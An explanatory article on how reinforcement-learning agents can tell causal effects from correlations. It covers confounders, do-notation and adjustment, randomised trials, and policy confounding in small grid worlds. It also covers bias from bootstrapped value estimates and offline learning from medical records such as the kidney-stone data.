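# Correlation and causation in how agents learn the consequences of their actions

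## Correlation, causal effect and experiment

Two events are correlated when learning that one has happened changes the probability of the other. One event has a causal effect on another when bringing it about changes that probability. Correlation and causal effect often differ. For example, people who visit a doctor are ill more often than people who do not, but staying away from the doctor makes nobody healthier. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) takes this example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An agent that chooses actions for their results needs to know the causal effect, but records of what other people or machines did often show only the correlation. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists have worked out when the causal effect can be inferred from such records and when an experiment is needed.

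### Agents, returns and values

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from reward. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, possibly with some randomness, by which it chooses an action based on what it has observed. The return is the total reward it collects from some moment on. For a robot that earns one unit of reward per can it picks up, the return is the number of cans it picks up from then until it stops.

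In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto define the value of a state as the expected return from that state. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate action values can simply take the action with the highest value. An action's estimated value should be the return that the action would cause, but a careless estimate may instead be the return that happened to accompany it.

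An agent can learn these numbers online or offline. Online, it acts, records what follows, changes its policy and acts again. Offline, it learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try out actions itself. Another policy, called the behaviour policy, produced those records. It may have been that of a human driver, a physician or an older program. The records are observational data to the learner because it did not choose the actions in them.

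The phrase "learned values" can mean predictions of return, such as action values and state values, but it can also mean a learned reward, which is a function meant to give how good an outcome is. Often nobody has written down a reward, and the learner has to work out what people want from their choices or ratings. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) treats learning from an expert whose reward function is not fully known as a separate task. An agent can be right in one sense and wrong in the other. For example, it may predict exactly what a sprinkler does to a lawn but be mistaken about whether the owner wants the grass green. Correlation can mislead the agent in both senses, because an action may go with a high return without producing it, and a feature of an outcome may go with people's approval without being what they approve of.

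### Shorts and ice cream

Suppose the sun shines on half of all days. When it shines, 90% of people wear shorts and 80% buy ice cream; when it does not, 10% wear shorts and 20% buy ice cream. Once the weather is fixed, clothes make no difference to purchases. An observer notes the clothes and purchases of 1,000 people over many days but never looks at the sky. On average the sample has this make-up:

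| Weather (hidden from the observer) | Clothes | People | Buy ice cream | Share buying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun | Shorts | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Sun | No shorts | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| No sun | Shorts | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| No sun | No shorts | 450 | 90 | 20% |

Without the weather column, the observer finds that 370 of the 500 people in shorts (74%) buy ice cream, compared with 130 of the other 500 (26%).

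The 74% is accurate as a prediction, so a seller who sees someone in shorts should expect a sale about three times in four. But handing out free shorts to passers-by would not increase sales. The shorts do not change the weather, so only half the people given them will be out in the sun, and the chance of a sale is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as before.

Sunshine is a confounder here. *Causal Inference I* (Gardos, 2026) defines a confounder as a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates an association between them that does not come from one causing the other.

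A causal graph represents such a situation with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. In this example, arrows run from sunshine to shorts and from sunshine to ice cream, but there is none between shorts and ice cream. That missing arrow is the graph's strongest assumption. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that an arrow only allows for an influence, whose strength the data may then reveal, whereas a missing arrow is a claim that there is none. The probability of any combination of events is the product of the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes, which here is P(sun) × P(shorts | sun) × P(ice cream | sun).

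### Setting an action and observing it

The expression P(y | a) is the probability of outcome y among the cases in which action a happened. Conditioning on shorts, for example, selects the records of people who chose to wear them. Pearl writes P(y | do(a)) for the probability of y if someone outside the system set the action to a in every case. The causal effect of shorts on ice cream is the difference between P(ice cream | do(shorts)) and P(ice cream | do(no shorts)).

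On the graph, do(a) removes every arrow that points into a and leaves the others in place. The action no longer depends on its usual causes, while the rest of the world works as before. In the formula for the probabilities, the factor P(shorts | sun) drops out, leaving P(sun) × P(ice cream | sun). Summing this over sunny and sunless days gives a 50% probability of ice cream for both do(shorts) and do(no shorts). The causal effect is therefore zero, although the gap in the observer's records is 48 percentage points.

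Collecting more records of the same kind does not help. With 100 people in shorts, the observed share of buyers will usually fall within about 9 points of 74%, with 10,000 within 1 point, and with a million within a tenth of a point. The estimate settles on 74%, and a larger sample does not move it towards 50%. Pearl makes the general point by comparing assumptions about what causes what with an analyst's initial guesses about the numbers in Bayesian statistics. The guesses matter less as data come in, but the causal assumptions still matter however large the sample is.

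The mistake can be fatal. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but physicians prefer to prescribe it to people at high risk of a fatal heart attack or stroke. People who take aspirin therefore die one and a half times as often as those who do not. A doctor who mistakes this correlation for the effect of aspirin will withhold a drug that would have saved some of her patients, and collecting the same data on more patients would only make her more confident in the wrong conclusion.

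### Adjusting for a confounder

Had the observer written down the weather, the records would have been enough. With z standing for the confounder, the adjustment formula is

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

where Σ_z means adding up over all the values that z can take. Ordinary conditioning has almost the same form:

P(y | a) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z | a)

Conditioning and adjustment average the same two values but weight them differently. Conditioning on shorts gives sunny days a weight of 0.9, because nine in ten people in shorts are out in the sun, and the result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Adjustment gives sunny days a weight of 0.5, because half of all days are sunny, and the result is 0.50. In practice, analysts often adjust by regression. In a teaching example by Gardos, the true effect of ice cream is zero, and its estimated slope is 0.032 without temperature in the regression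 and −0.007 with it.

The formula is valid only for the right choice of z. Pearl's test for this, the back-door criterion, requires that no variable in z be an effect of the action and that z block every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. The path from shorts through sunshine to ice cream begins with such an arrow, and including sunshine in z blocks it.

Adjusting for more variables is not always safer. If two causes share an effect, the path between them through that effect is blocked, and adjusting for the effect opens it. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but someone who knows that at least one came up tails can infer from heads on one coin that the other is tails.

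The direct causes of the action always work as z, provided the analyst has recorded them. This matters for an agent that knows which inputs its own policy used.

The records must also contain the cases that the formula refers to. If nobody ever wore shorts on a sunless day, there would be no data for estimating P(ice cream | shorts, no sun), and the sum could not be completed. *Introduction to Causal Inference* (Neal, 2020) calls the required condition overlap, or positivity. It requires that the action of interest has a nonzero probability at every value of z that occurs. Even when overlap holds, the relevant cases may be too rare for it to be of much practical use. In the table above, the estimate for shorts without sun rests on 50 people out of 1,000. If only one person in a thousand wore shorts on sunless days, an observer would need about 2,000 records to find a single case. An analyst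 can make up for missing cases by extrapolating from similar ones, but the answer then depends on the extrapolation.

No calculation on the records can show that the list of confounders is complete. Pearl stresses that statistical methods alone can neither detect nor correct confounding, and that someone must first make a judgement about the causal relations. He also describes methods that work despite a hidden confounder, for instance by using a recorded step between the action and its outcome, but these also require someone to assume a causal graph first.

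### Randomising

An experimenter can find the causal effect without knowing the weather. She flips a coin for each person and hands out shorts on heads and long trousers on tails. The coin is now the only cause of what people wear, so an arrow from the coin replaces the arrow from sunshine to shorts, which do(a) also removes. Since the coin has no connection with the weather, about half of the 500 people in shorts are out in the sun. Of those 250, 200 buy ice cream, as do 50 of the 250 without sun. In these records, 250 of the 500 people in shorts buy ice cream, so conditioning on shorts gives the causal answer of 50%.

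She did not have to measure the sunshine, or even suspect that it mattered. This is the main advantage of an experiment over adjustment, which protects only against confounders that somebody thought of and recorded. *Causal Inference* explains the result through exchangeability: if the two groups had swapped treatments, each treatment would have had the same results, because chance alone decided which group received it. Collecting more data now helps too. In a small experiment, one group may by chance get more of the sunny days, but this error shrinks towards zero as the experiment grows.

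The choice has to be independent of the hidden causes of the outcome, even when the experimenter makes it. *Causal Inference* gives the example of a person on a pavement who wants to know whether looking up at the sky makes passers-by look up. The person could find out by tossing a coin as each passer-by approaches to decide whether to look up. Looking up for men and straight ahead for women would not work, since men and women may differ in how readily they follow someone's gaze. The coin need not be fair, and its bias may depend on something the experimenter has recorded. A hospital could give a transplant at random to 75% of its critical patients and 50% of the others, as long as it adjusts for the patients' condition when comparing outcomes.

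An experiment measures an average effect. In the same textbook's imaginary population of 20, a heart transplant kills six people who would have lived and saves six who would have died, so the average effect is zero even though the treatment determines whether twelve people live or die. An agent that learns online can also run trials, and under certain conditions its own choices count as interventions even if it doesn't choose at random.

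### What observation alone can settle

The observer who has data only on clothes and purchases cannot tell which of two causal graphs is correct. In the first, hidden sunshine leads people both to wear shorts and to buy ice cream. In the second, a single arrow runs from shorts to ice cream, half of all people wear shorts, and wearing them raises the chance of a purchase from 26% to 74%. Both graphs predict the same values for everything the observer could ever collect, but the chance of a purchase under do(shorts) is 50% in the first and 74% in the second. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that different causal models can generate the same probabilities, and that the effect of an intervention depends on the model. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues find the same problem in an example with a sprinkler and a lawn, where the joint probabilities of "sprinkler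 on" and "grass green" do not determine which to treat as the cause.

The order of events rules out some causal explanations. Buying ice cream in the afternoon cannot have caused anyone to put on shorts that morning. Schulte and Poupart apply the same principle to reinforcement learning, where a reward comes after an action and so cannot have caused it. But the order of events does not rule out a common cause that came before both, such as the sun, which was up before anyone put on shorts or bought ice cream.

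Observation can also rule out some graphs by showing that variables are independent. Suppose the observer records the weather and finds that 80% of people buy ice cream on sunny days and 20% on other days, whatever they wear. Shorts and ice cream are then independent given the weather. This counts against a direct arrow between them, unless a further hidden cause happens to cancel its effect exactly. (Methods that search for causal graphs in data have to assume that such coincidences do not occur, an assumption Pearl calls faithfulness.) The figures also exclude a graph in which shorts and ice cream are separate causes of sunshine, because they would then be independent over all days taken together, and the rates of 74% and 26% differ widely.

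Three graphs remain. In the first, sunshine causes both shorts and ice cream. In the second, shorts cause sunshine, and sunshine causes ice cream. In the third, ice cream causes sunshine, and sunshine causes shorts. All three imply that shorts and ice cream are independent given the weather, and no other independence, so each can fit the table perfectly. If the second graph were correct, putting on shorts would bring the sun out with probability 0.9, and do(shorts) would raise the chance of buying ice cream to 74%. People reject that graph because they already know, from sources other than the table, that clothes don't affect the weather.

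## Why an agent's own trials reveal causal effects

The experimenter with the coin could find the effect of shorts because the coin flips did not depend on the weather. An agent in training seldom chooses its actions at random. A program that sells ice cream and observes the weather may well hand out more shorts on sunny days, when more people buy ice cream anyway. Schulte and Poupart argue that such an agent can still learn causal effects from ordinary conditional averages, provided it records whatever its choices depended on. This is possible because a confounder has to influence the action, and an agent that learns from its own actions can have access to everything that influences them.

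### The argument step by step

Let h stand for everything the action depended on, which includes the current observation and any earlier observations and actions that the policy takes into account. Let u stand for hidden facts that also affect the reward r. The policy picks action a with probability π(a | h), so the probability of a whole episode of one action is

P(h, u, a, r) = P(h, u) × π(a | h) × P(r | h, u, a)

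The hidden facts do not appear in the middle factor, because the policy has no access to them except through h. Someone who knows h and then sees the action therefore learns nothing more about u:

P(u | h, a) = P(h, u) π(a | h) / Σ_u′ P(h, u′) π(a | h) = P(u | h)

The factor π(a | h) is the same in every term of the sum, so it cancels. Averaging the reward over the hidden facts then gives

P(r | h, a) = Σ_u P(r | h, u, a) P(u | h, a) = Σ_u P(r | h, u, a) P(u | h) = P(r | h, do(a))

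The last equality holds because do(a) deletes only the factor π(a | h). If the record omits a cause of the action, P(u | h, a) can differ from P(u | h), and the estimate is biased when they do. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) also notes this bias.

Schulte and Poupart prove the result as a general lemma about causal graphs. If a record x includes every direct cause of the action, then P(y | x, a) = P(y | x, do(a)) for any outcome y. They call such a record action-sufficient. The learner does not need to know the causal graph or which of its inputs are confounders. A random number generator inside the policy is also a cause of the action, but it affects nothing else, so the equation still holds if the record omits it.

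The result also holds for action values. The value of an action is the expected reward plus the expected value of the situation that follows. If observing an action and setting it give the same probabilities for the reward and the next situation, they also give the same action value. In Schulte and Poupart's proof, a "situation" includes the agent's beliefs about what it cannot see, which it updates using everything it has observed and done. The guarantee does not extend to an agent that treats only its latest observation as the situation.

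Even a complete record leaves some causal questions open. A hockey player can learn from experience how often a shot would succeed in a given position. After a miss, she may also ask whether a different choice would have worked on that occasion. The miss is evidence about hidden facts, such as how alert the goalkeeper was. Schulte and Poupart show that conditional probabilities alone are not enough to answer such hindsight questions, even when the agent learns online.

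### Which kinds of learning qualify

Schulte and Poupart sort the common kinds of training by whether they meet a condition called observation-equivalence. It holds when the policy that produced the data and the policy the agent is learning rely on the same observations. Online learning meets the condition because the agent produces its own data. The learner then sees every cause of the recorded actions, so the data are action-sufficient and the lemma applies.

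The two policies can still differ. Many agents explore with an ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action they currently rate highest. Others keep a replay buffer, a store of experience from earlier versions of their policy. Learning about one policy from another policy's data is called off-policy learning, and learning about a policy from its own data is called on-policy learning.

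| Setting | Source of the data | Do conditional probabilities give causal effects? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online, on-policy | The agent's current policy | Yes |
| Online, off-policy | The agent's exploring policy or its earlier policies | Yes |
| Offline, on-policy | The same policy that the learner is evaluating | Yes |
| Offline, off-policy, nothing hidden | Another agent that sees what the learner sees, such as a master playing Go | Yes |
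| Offline, off-policy, something hidden | Another agent that may see more than the learner | Not in general |

Schulte and Poupart give an example from sport. A player is healthy half the time and close to the goal half the time, and shoots only when both are true. The goalkeeper is unwell half the time, and a shot scores only when the goalkeeper is unwell and the player is healthy. A player who knows her own health finds that when she is healthy, half her shots from close range score, which is also the causal effect of shooting. A coach who cannot see her health also finds in his records that half the shots from close range score. But if he orders a shot whenever a player is close to the goal, half of those players will be unwell, and only a quarter of the shots will score.

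In the later version of the argument, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), Schulte and Poupart ask whether the learner could itself carry out the behaviour policy. The coach could not follow the rule "shoot if healthy and close", because he does not know who is healthy. An agent that learns from other agents' records often also lacks information that those agents acted on.

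### The policy gradient as a running experiment

Policy-gradient training shows how an agent can use its own trials without ever mentioning causes. The training program adjusts the parameters θ of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in whatever direction raises the expected return. For a task with a single action, the expected return in situation h is

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a | h) Q(h, a)

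where Q(h, a) is the expected return under do(a). Changing θ alters how often the agent picks an action but not what the action does, so

∇J = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | h) Q(h, a)

where ∇ stands for the rate of change as θ changes. Suppose the agent can only hand out shorts, with probability p, or trousers, with probability 1 − p. The sum is then ∇p × (Q(shorts) − Q(trousers)), which is the causal effect of shorts over trousers times the rate at which p responds to the parameters.

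In a longer task, Q also depends on θ, because the agent's later choices contribute to the return. The value of a situation is V(h) = Σ_a π_θ(a | h) Q(h, a), and the product rule gives

∇V(h) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | h) Q(h, a) + Σ_a π_θ(a | h) ∇Q(h, a)

The parameters do not affect the immediate reward of a given action or the chances of reaching each next situation. So ∇Q(h, a) is the expected value of ∇V in the next situation, and the same step applies there. Repeating this step to the end of the task gives the policy gradient theorem, which expresses ∇V as a sum of terms like the first one, for every situation the agent passes through.

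The agent does not know Q, so it cannot compute the sum directly, but *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives a form that it can estimate by sampling. The agent draws an action from its policy, observes the return and multiplies it by ∇π_θ(a | h) / π_θ(a | h). Dividing by the probability compensates for rarely taken actions, so an action taken one time in a hundred counts a hundred times as much per trial. Statisticians weight people in the same way when an experiment assigns treatments with unequal probabilities. Each training episode is thus a trial in which the assignment probabilities are known exactly.

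If the ice-cream agent earns one unit per sale and decides by coin flip, both actions have a value of 0.5 and the gradient averages zero. A program that used the observer's 74% and 26% as the two action values would instead increase p in proportion to their difference, 0.48.

Programs usually subtract V(h) from the return, which gives the advantage, A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h). Subtracting the same number for every action makes single samples less noisy. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the actions' probabilities always sum to one and so their changes sum to zero. Suau cites an argument by Pan and colleagues that the advantage measures an action's causal effect on the return. Suau also shows that when h includes everything relevant, the advantage equals (1 − π(a | h)) times the difference between the action's value and the average value of the alternatives, weighted by how often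 the policy picks them.

### How many trials it takes, and what they cost

Suppose the agent randomly gives 100 people shorts and another 100 trousers. On average, half of each group will buy, and the standard error of the difference between their buying rates is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 0.07. In about 19 out of 20 such trials, the difference will lie between −0.14 and 0.14. The gap of 0.48 in the observer's records is almost seven standard errors from zero, so 200 people are enough to rule out a causal effect of that size.

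*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) states that a learner will eventually infer the right effects of its actions if it collects enough data from its own interactions. The amount needed can be very large. Small effects take far more trials, because halving the error requires four times as many people. To bring the standard error down to 0.01, the agent would need 5,000 people in each group.

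The agent's trials also reduce its reward. Suppose trousers lead to a sale 60% of the time and shorts 50%, and the agent already rates trousers higher. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it gives shorts to 5% of customers. After 2,000 customers it has tried shorts 100 times and lost about ten sales. The standard error of the difference is still 0.05, so the true difference of 0.10 is only two standard errors from zero. An agent that never explores avoids losing those ten sales. But if it prefers shorts because of chance results in its first few trials, it will lose a sale for every ten customers for as long as it runs and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

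In some tasks, a bad trial can be dangerous. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) point out in *Bad Habits* that an agent in a safety-critical task has to stay within certain bounds, which limits how much it can explore. Developers can avoid the danger by training the agent in a simulator, where they can also vary the surroundings at random. Random actions can change which policy is best. For example, the shortest path may run along the edge of a cliff, but a robot that sometimes takes a random step does better to keep away from the edge.

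### Inputs missing from the record

Schulte and Poupart's argument assumes that an agent is "transparent to itself". Whether that is true depends on what its developers chose to log. Suppose the ice-cream agent has a camera pointed at the sky and gives shorts to 90% of customers on sunny days and 10% on other days, but its developers discard the images to save space. The log will then reproduce the observer's misleading 74% and 26%, even though the agent took every action itself and learned online.

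The same thing can happen less visibly. A human operator may take over in emergencies without the log recording it, or the policy may carry a memory between steps that the program estimating values does not receive. In both cases, something the learner has no record of influences the action and may also be correlated with the outcome. A predictor that has detected a hidden inclination of the agent creates a similar problem. Developers can log all of the policy's inputs. They can also mark the steps on which the agent chose at random and compare outcomes on those steps only, as the experimenter did with her coin.

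A record can also contain too much. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a driver whose braking turns on the brake light. If the record is so coarse that braking and the light fall in the same time step, a learner may treat the light as part of the situation in which the driver decided to brake. The lemma still holds, but it now concerns the effect of braking with the light held fixed, and the records contain no cases of braking with the light off. Following de Haan and colleagues, Schulte and Poupart call the resulting mistakes "causal confusion".

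### Actions the agent never tries

The derivation divides by π(a | h), so it applies only to actions that the agent sometimes takes in situation h. This is the overlap condition again, and a complete record does not guarantee it. An agent that always hands out shorts on sunny days and trousers on other days has no data on trousers on sunny days or shorts on other days. A neural network will still produce values for these missing combinations, with no indication that they are guesses.

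An agent that never chooses at random may still try several actions in the same situation, because its policy changes as it learns. It then compares an earlier period with a later one. If it handed out trousers in its first month and shorts in its second, and an ice-cream van opened nearby in between, it will attribute the van's effect to the shorts. The proof in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) that repeated interventions converge on the true P(y | do(x)) therefore requires a world that stays the same. The number of trials in that result grows with one over the square of the permitted error, as in the trial with shorts.

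Long tasks make the gaps worse. A task with two actions at each of ten steps has 1,024 sequences, so an agent choosing at random will try a given sequence about once in 1,024 episodes. If only that sequence earns a reward, an agent can train for a long time without learning that its actions affect the reward.

### Actions that change more than the intended variable

A trial reveals the effect of what the agent did, but the agent may want to know the effect of something else in the world. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, observes that an agent in a physical environment can only move its own body and has no built-in action like "intervene on X". In one of his test environments, a room with buttons on three walls, the agent moves one square at a time. To press a particular button, it has to find a series of moves that ends next to that button.

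Chang and Geng define a condition, intervention independence, under which an action counts as setting a variable X to a value x. The agent's control signal must determine the action, independently of the usual causes of X and of any random influence on X. They prove that the outcome then has the same probabilities as under do(x). The proof replaces the rule that normally gives X its value with a constant and leaves every other rule in place. They have in mind language models that use tools, for instance to run code or write to a database. The condition fails if the supposed intervention passes through the process the agent is reasoning about, as when the agent rephrases a prompt to the same language model.

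Their condition covers how the agent comes to act, and the proof assumes that the action directly changes only X. Suppose a coin decides who gets shorts from a stall beside an ice-cream van and who gets trousers from a stall across the park. If being near the van raises ice-cream sales from 50% to 60%, the trial will show a difference of 0.10. That is the effect of sending someone to the stall by the van, and it would be enough for an agent that only has to choose between the two stalls. But it is not the effect of the shorts themselves, as the agent would discover if it started sending them by post. Repeating the trial with more people would not correct the mistake, but handing out both garments from the same stall would.

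### Habits that stand in for causes

An agent's own success can also create a misleading correlation. Suau and colleagues demonstrate this in a maze where the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to remember it to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent can always see its own location. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step.

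After some training, the agent takes one path when the signal is green and another when it is purple. Its location then identifies the right goal just as well as the signal does, so the network can stop using the signal without performing worse, as long as the agent keeps to those two paths. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, could no longer choose the correct goal.

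Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the features of a situation s that the network still uses. The policy confounds these features if

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward in the situations that the agent actually visits under its policy π. On the right, someone sets the features from outside, and everything the network ignores can take any possible value. An agent that arrives at the green goal by habit always earns 1. If someone places it there, it may earn 1 or lose 1, depending on a signal it no longer uses. The lemma remains true, since it concerns the whole of h, including the signal, but the network has thrown part of h away.

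The effect does not depend on memory. In another of the small grid worlds, the agent can see its row and column at every step, but its usual route never enters the bottom row, so it learns to ignore which row it is in. When a diversion sign then forces it into the bottom row, it goes off course. In all three worlds, the PPO agents' returns in the altered version rose at first, then fell once the agents had settled on one route.

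Varied experience often prevented this. DQN, an algorithm that learns action values from a replay buffer, performed optimally in both the original and the altered worlds when the buffer held 100,000 experiences. When it held only the latest 10,000, performance in the icy maze declined because nearly all of those experiences came from the same few routes. The small buffer was enough if DQN kept taking random actions 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also worked in the maze. It did not work in a corridor where the agent had to fetch a key at one end before opening a door at the other, presumably because a few random steps seldom bring an agent to the door without the key.

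Suau's follow-up offers a remedy that needs no extra exploration. In a small batch of training data, all the situations that look alike to the network may really be the same situation. Training on raw action values then strengthens whatever the agent usually does there. Advantages are smaller for situation-action pairs that are common under the policy, which gives rare pairs more influence. In three simple environments, agents that learned from advantages coped with being off their usual routes, while those that learned from raw action values did not. But PPO, which failed in the earlier tests, normally uses advantages too. Suau finds that batch size and the way the program rescales the advantages can make a large difference, so the remedy seems to depend on such details. The evidence from both papers comes from very small environments, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem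 is in realistic tasks. They cite reports of agents in larger environments that relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to tell where they were in a task.

### Value estimates that undo the experiment

An agent may run a sound experiment and still get the wrong answer because of how it computes values. Suppose a machine is in good condition half the time, and the agent cannot observe its condition. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a return of 1 if the condition is good and 0 if it is bad. A gauge reports the condition with 90% accuracy, reading "high" for good and "low" for bad. Before reading the gauge, the agent can leave it alone or set it to "high" by hand. Setting the gauge does not affect the machine's condition, so both actions have a true value of 0.5.

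An agent that averages full returns will find this out. It records the final return of every episode in which it set the gauge, and half of those returns are 1.

Many algorithms, including DQN, use one-step bootstrapping instead. They estimate an action's value as the immediate reward plus the current estimate for the next situation, without waiting for the episode to end. Setting the gauge leads to the situation "gauge reads high". If the agent rarely touches the gauge, nearly all high readings are genuine, and 90% of them are followed by a return of 1. The algorithm therefore estimates the value of setting the gauge at close to 0.9.

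Suppose the agent sets the gauge to high in 100 of 1,000 episodes, chosen at random, and the machine is in good condition in 50 of them. In the other 900 episodes, the gauge reads high 450 times, and the machine is good in 405 of those. A high reading therefore precedes a return of 1 in 455 out of 550 episodes, or 83%. In general, if the agent sets the gauge in a fraction f of episodes, the estimate settles at (0.9 + 0.1f) / (1 + f), which is too high by 0.4 × (1 − f) / (1 + f).

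| Episodes in which the agent sets the gauge | One-step estimate for setting it | One-step estimate for leaving it alone | True value of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The error in the estimate for setting the gauge shrinks as the agent sets it more often, because the agent's own false readings lower the average for "high". But those false readings also make the estimate for leaving the gauge alone too low, since half of the untouched gauges read high and the algorithm undervalues those readings. Setting the gauge therefore looks better than leaving it alone at every frequency in the table. Even with a penalty of 0.1 each time, the agent would keep setting the gauge, although doing so has no benefit.

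The trial was sound, since the agent chose at random and recorded what it did. The error came from giving one value to two different situations, a high reading caused by the machine and one the agent caused itself. Suau defines the value of such a merged situation as the average over its cases, weighted by how often the policy visits each. His action values come from full returns, so merging does not affect them. A wrong value V(h) also does little harm when a program subtracts it to get the advantage, because it is the same for every action. Bootstrapping, however, uses the wrong value in place of what followed the action.

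Full returns give noisier estimates than bootstrapping. After 1,000 episodes with the gauge set in 1% of them, an average of full returns uses ten trials and has a standard error of 0.16. The bootstrapped estimate uses about 505 high readings and has a standard error of about 0.014, although it is wrong by 0.39. In a long task the difference in noise can be much larger, since a full return includes random variation from every later step. The agent can keep bootstrapping if it remembers whether it set the gauge itself. It then learns a value of 0.9 for high readings it did not cause and 0.5 for those it did, and the one-step estimate for both actions is 0.5.

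## Action values learned from other agents' records

When an agent's records leave out information it acted on, the action values that an offline learner estimates from them depend on both what the actions do and why the agent chose them. Medical records are a well-known example, because doctors often choose treatments for reasons that also affect recovery.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

Charig and colleagues (1986), writing in the *British Medical Journal*, compared treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture in the back. They had these success rates:

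| Stone size | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B for both small and large stones, yet B did better overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened here because large stones are harder to treat, and most of A's patients had large stones while most of B's had small ones. Of the 343 patients with large stones, 263 received A, compared with 87 of the 357 patients with small stones.

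If size is the only confounder, the adjustment formula gives the causal answer. Small stones make up 51% of all cases, so

P(success | do(A)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833

P(success | do(B)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779

An agent that learned from the same records without the sizes would estimate 0.78 for A and 0.83 for B, so it would choose B for everybody. That would result in about five fewer successes per hundred patients than choosing A for everybody.

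The agent's estimates would change if the surgeons assigned patients differently, even if the operations stayed the same. Suppose they had swapped the two groups, using A on 270 small and 80 large stones and B on 87 small and 263 large. A would then have succeeded in 89% of its cases and B in 73%. The gap in the records would have gone from 5 points in favour of B to 15 points in favour of A.

### What the records allow without stone size

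Suppose the hospital never wrote down the size of the stones. Let q be the rate at which A would have worked for the 350 patients who had B. Then

P(success | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × q

Nobody gave those patients A, so without further assumptions q could be anything from 0 to 1. The success rate of A for all patients therefore lies between 0.39 and 0.89. The same argument puts B between 0.41 and 0.91. For any outcome y between 0 and 1, the general form is

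P(a) E[y | a] ≤ E[y | do(a)] ≤ P(a) E[y | a] + 1 − P(a)

where E stands for the average. The economist Charles Manski published these bounds in 1990. The distance between them is 1 − P(a), the share of cases in which the other agent did something else. Bareinboim and colleagues note that nobody can tighten them without more data or more assumptions.

The two ranges overlap almost completely, so they cannot rank the treatments. A could be better than B by as much as 48 points or worse by as much as 52. Other figures would not rank them either, because the lower bound for one action can never exceed the upper bound for another. The lower bound for an action a is at most P(a), and the upper bound for a different action b is at least 1 − P(b). Two shares of the same records cannot add up to more than 1, so P(a) is never greater than 1 − P(b). The bounds do exclude some claims, such as the claim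 that A would cure 95% of all patients.

### Assumptions that narrow the answer

An analyst might assume that the two groups of patients are similar enough that each treatment's success rate among those who did not receive it would have been within δ of its rate among those who did. The value of A is then within δ/2 of 0.78, and the value of B is within δ/2 of 0.826. If δ is below 0.046, the ranges do not overlap and B wrongly appears better. The full table implies that A would have worked for 88.5% of the patients who had B, a difference of 0.105. Allowing for a difference that large gives ranges that contain the correct values but overlap. A sensitivity limit like this narrows the range without giving a single figure, and one that is too strict can exclude the correct value.

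An instrument can give a single figure for an action's effect. It is a variable that influences the action, has no connection with the hidden causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose the operating theatre for open surgery is free in some weeks and busy in others, for reasons unconnected with the patients. In free weeks 70% of patients have open surgery, and in busy weeks 30% do. If 81.4% of patients recover in free weeks and 79.2% in busy weeks, the difference of 2.2 percentage points must come from the additional 40% of patients who had open surgery. Dividing 2.2 by 0.4 gives an effect of 5.5 percentage points.

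This is the effect for the average patient only if A's advantage is about the same for everyone, or at least no different for the patients whose treatment depends on the week. Instruments also need a lot of data. With 350 patients in each kind of week, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, larger than the effect.

A proxy is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden confounder imperfectly. Suppose a nurse guessed the size of each stone from the patient's symptoms and was right 80% of the time, regardless of treatment and outcome. Adjusting for the guess as if it were the true size gives 79.6% for A and 81.2% for B, so B still looks better. But an analyst who knows the nurse's error rate can undo the mistakes. On average, the nurse would label 122.2 of the 350 patients who had A as having small stones. If s of them really do, then

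122.2 = 0.8 × s + 0.2 × (350 − s)

and s is 87, as in the table. The same calculation recovers the number of successes for each size and treatment, and with them the correct answer. If nobody knows the error rate, the analyst needs further proxies and assumptions about how they are related. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their proxy-based method for offline learning, PACE, earned 65% more reward under confounding, in test environments that they had built themselves.

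The method that uses a recorded step w between the action and its outcome, known as front-door adjustment, also gives a single figure:

E[y | do(a)] = Σ_w P(w | a) Σ_a′ E[y | w, a′] P(a′)

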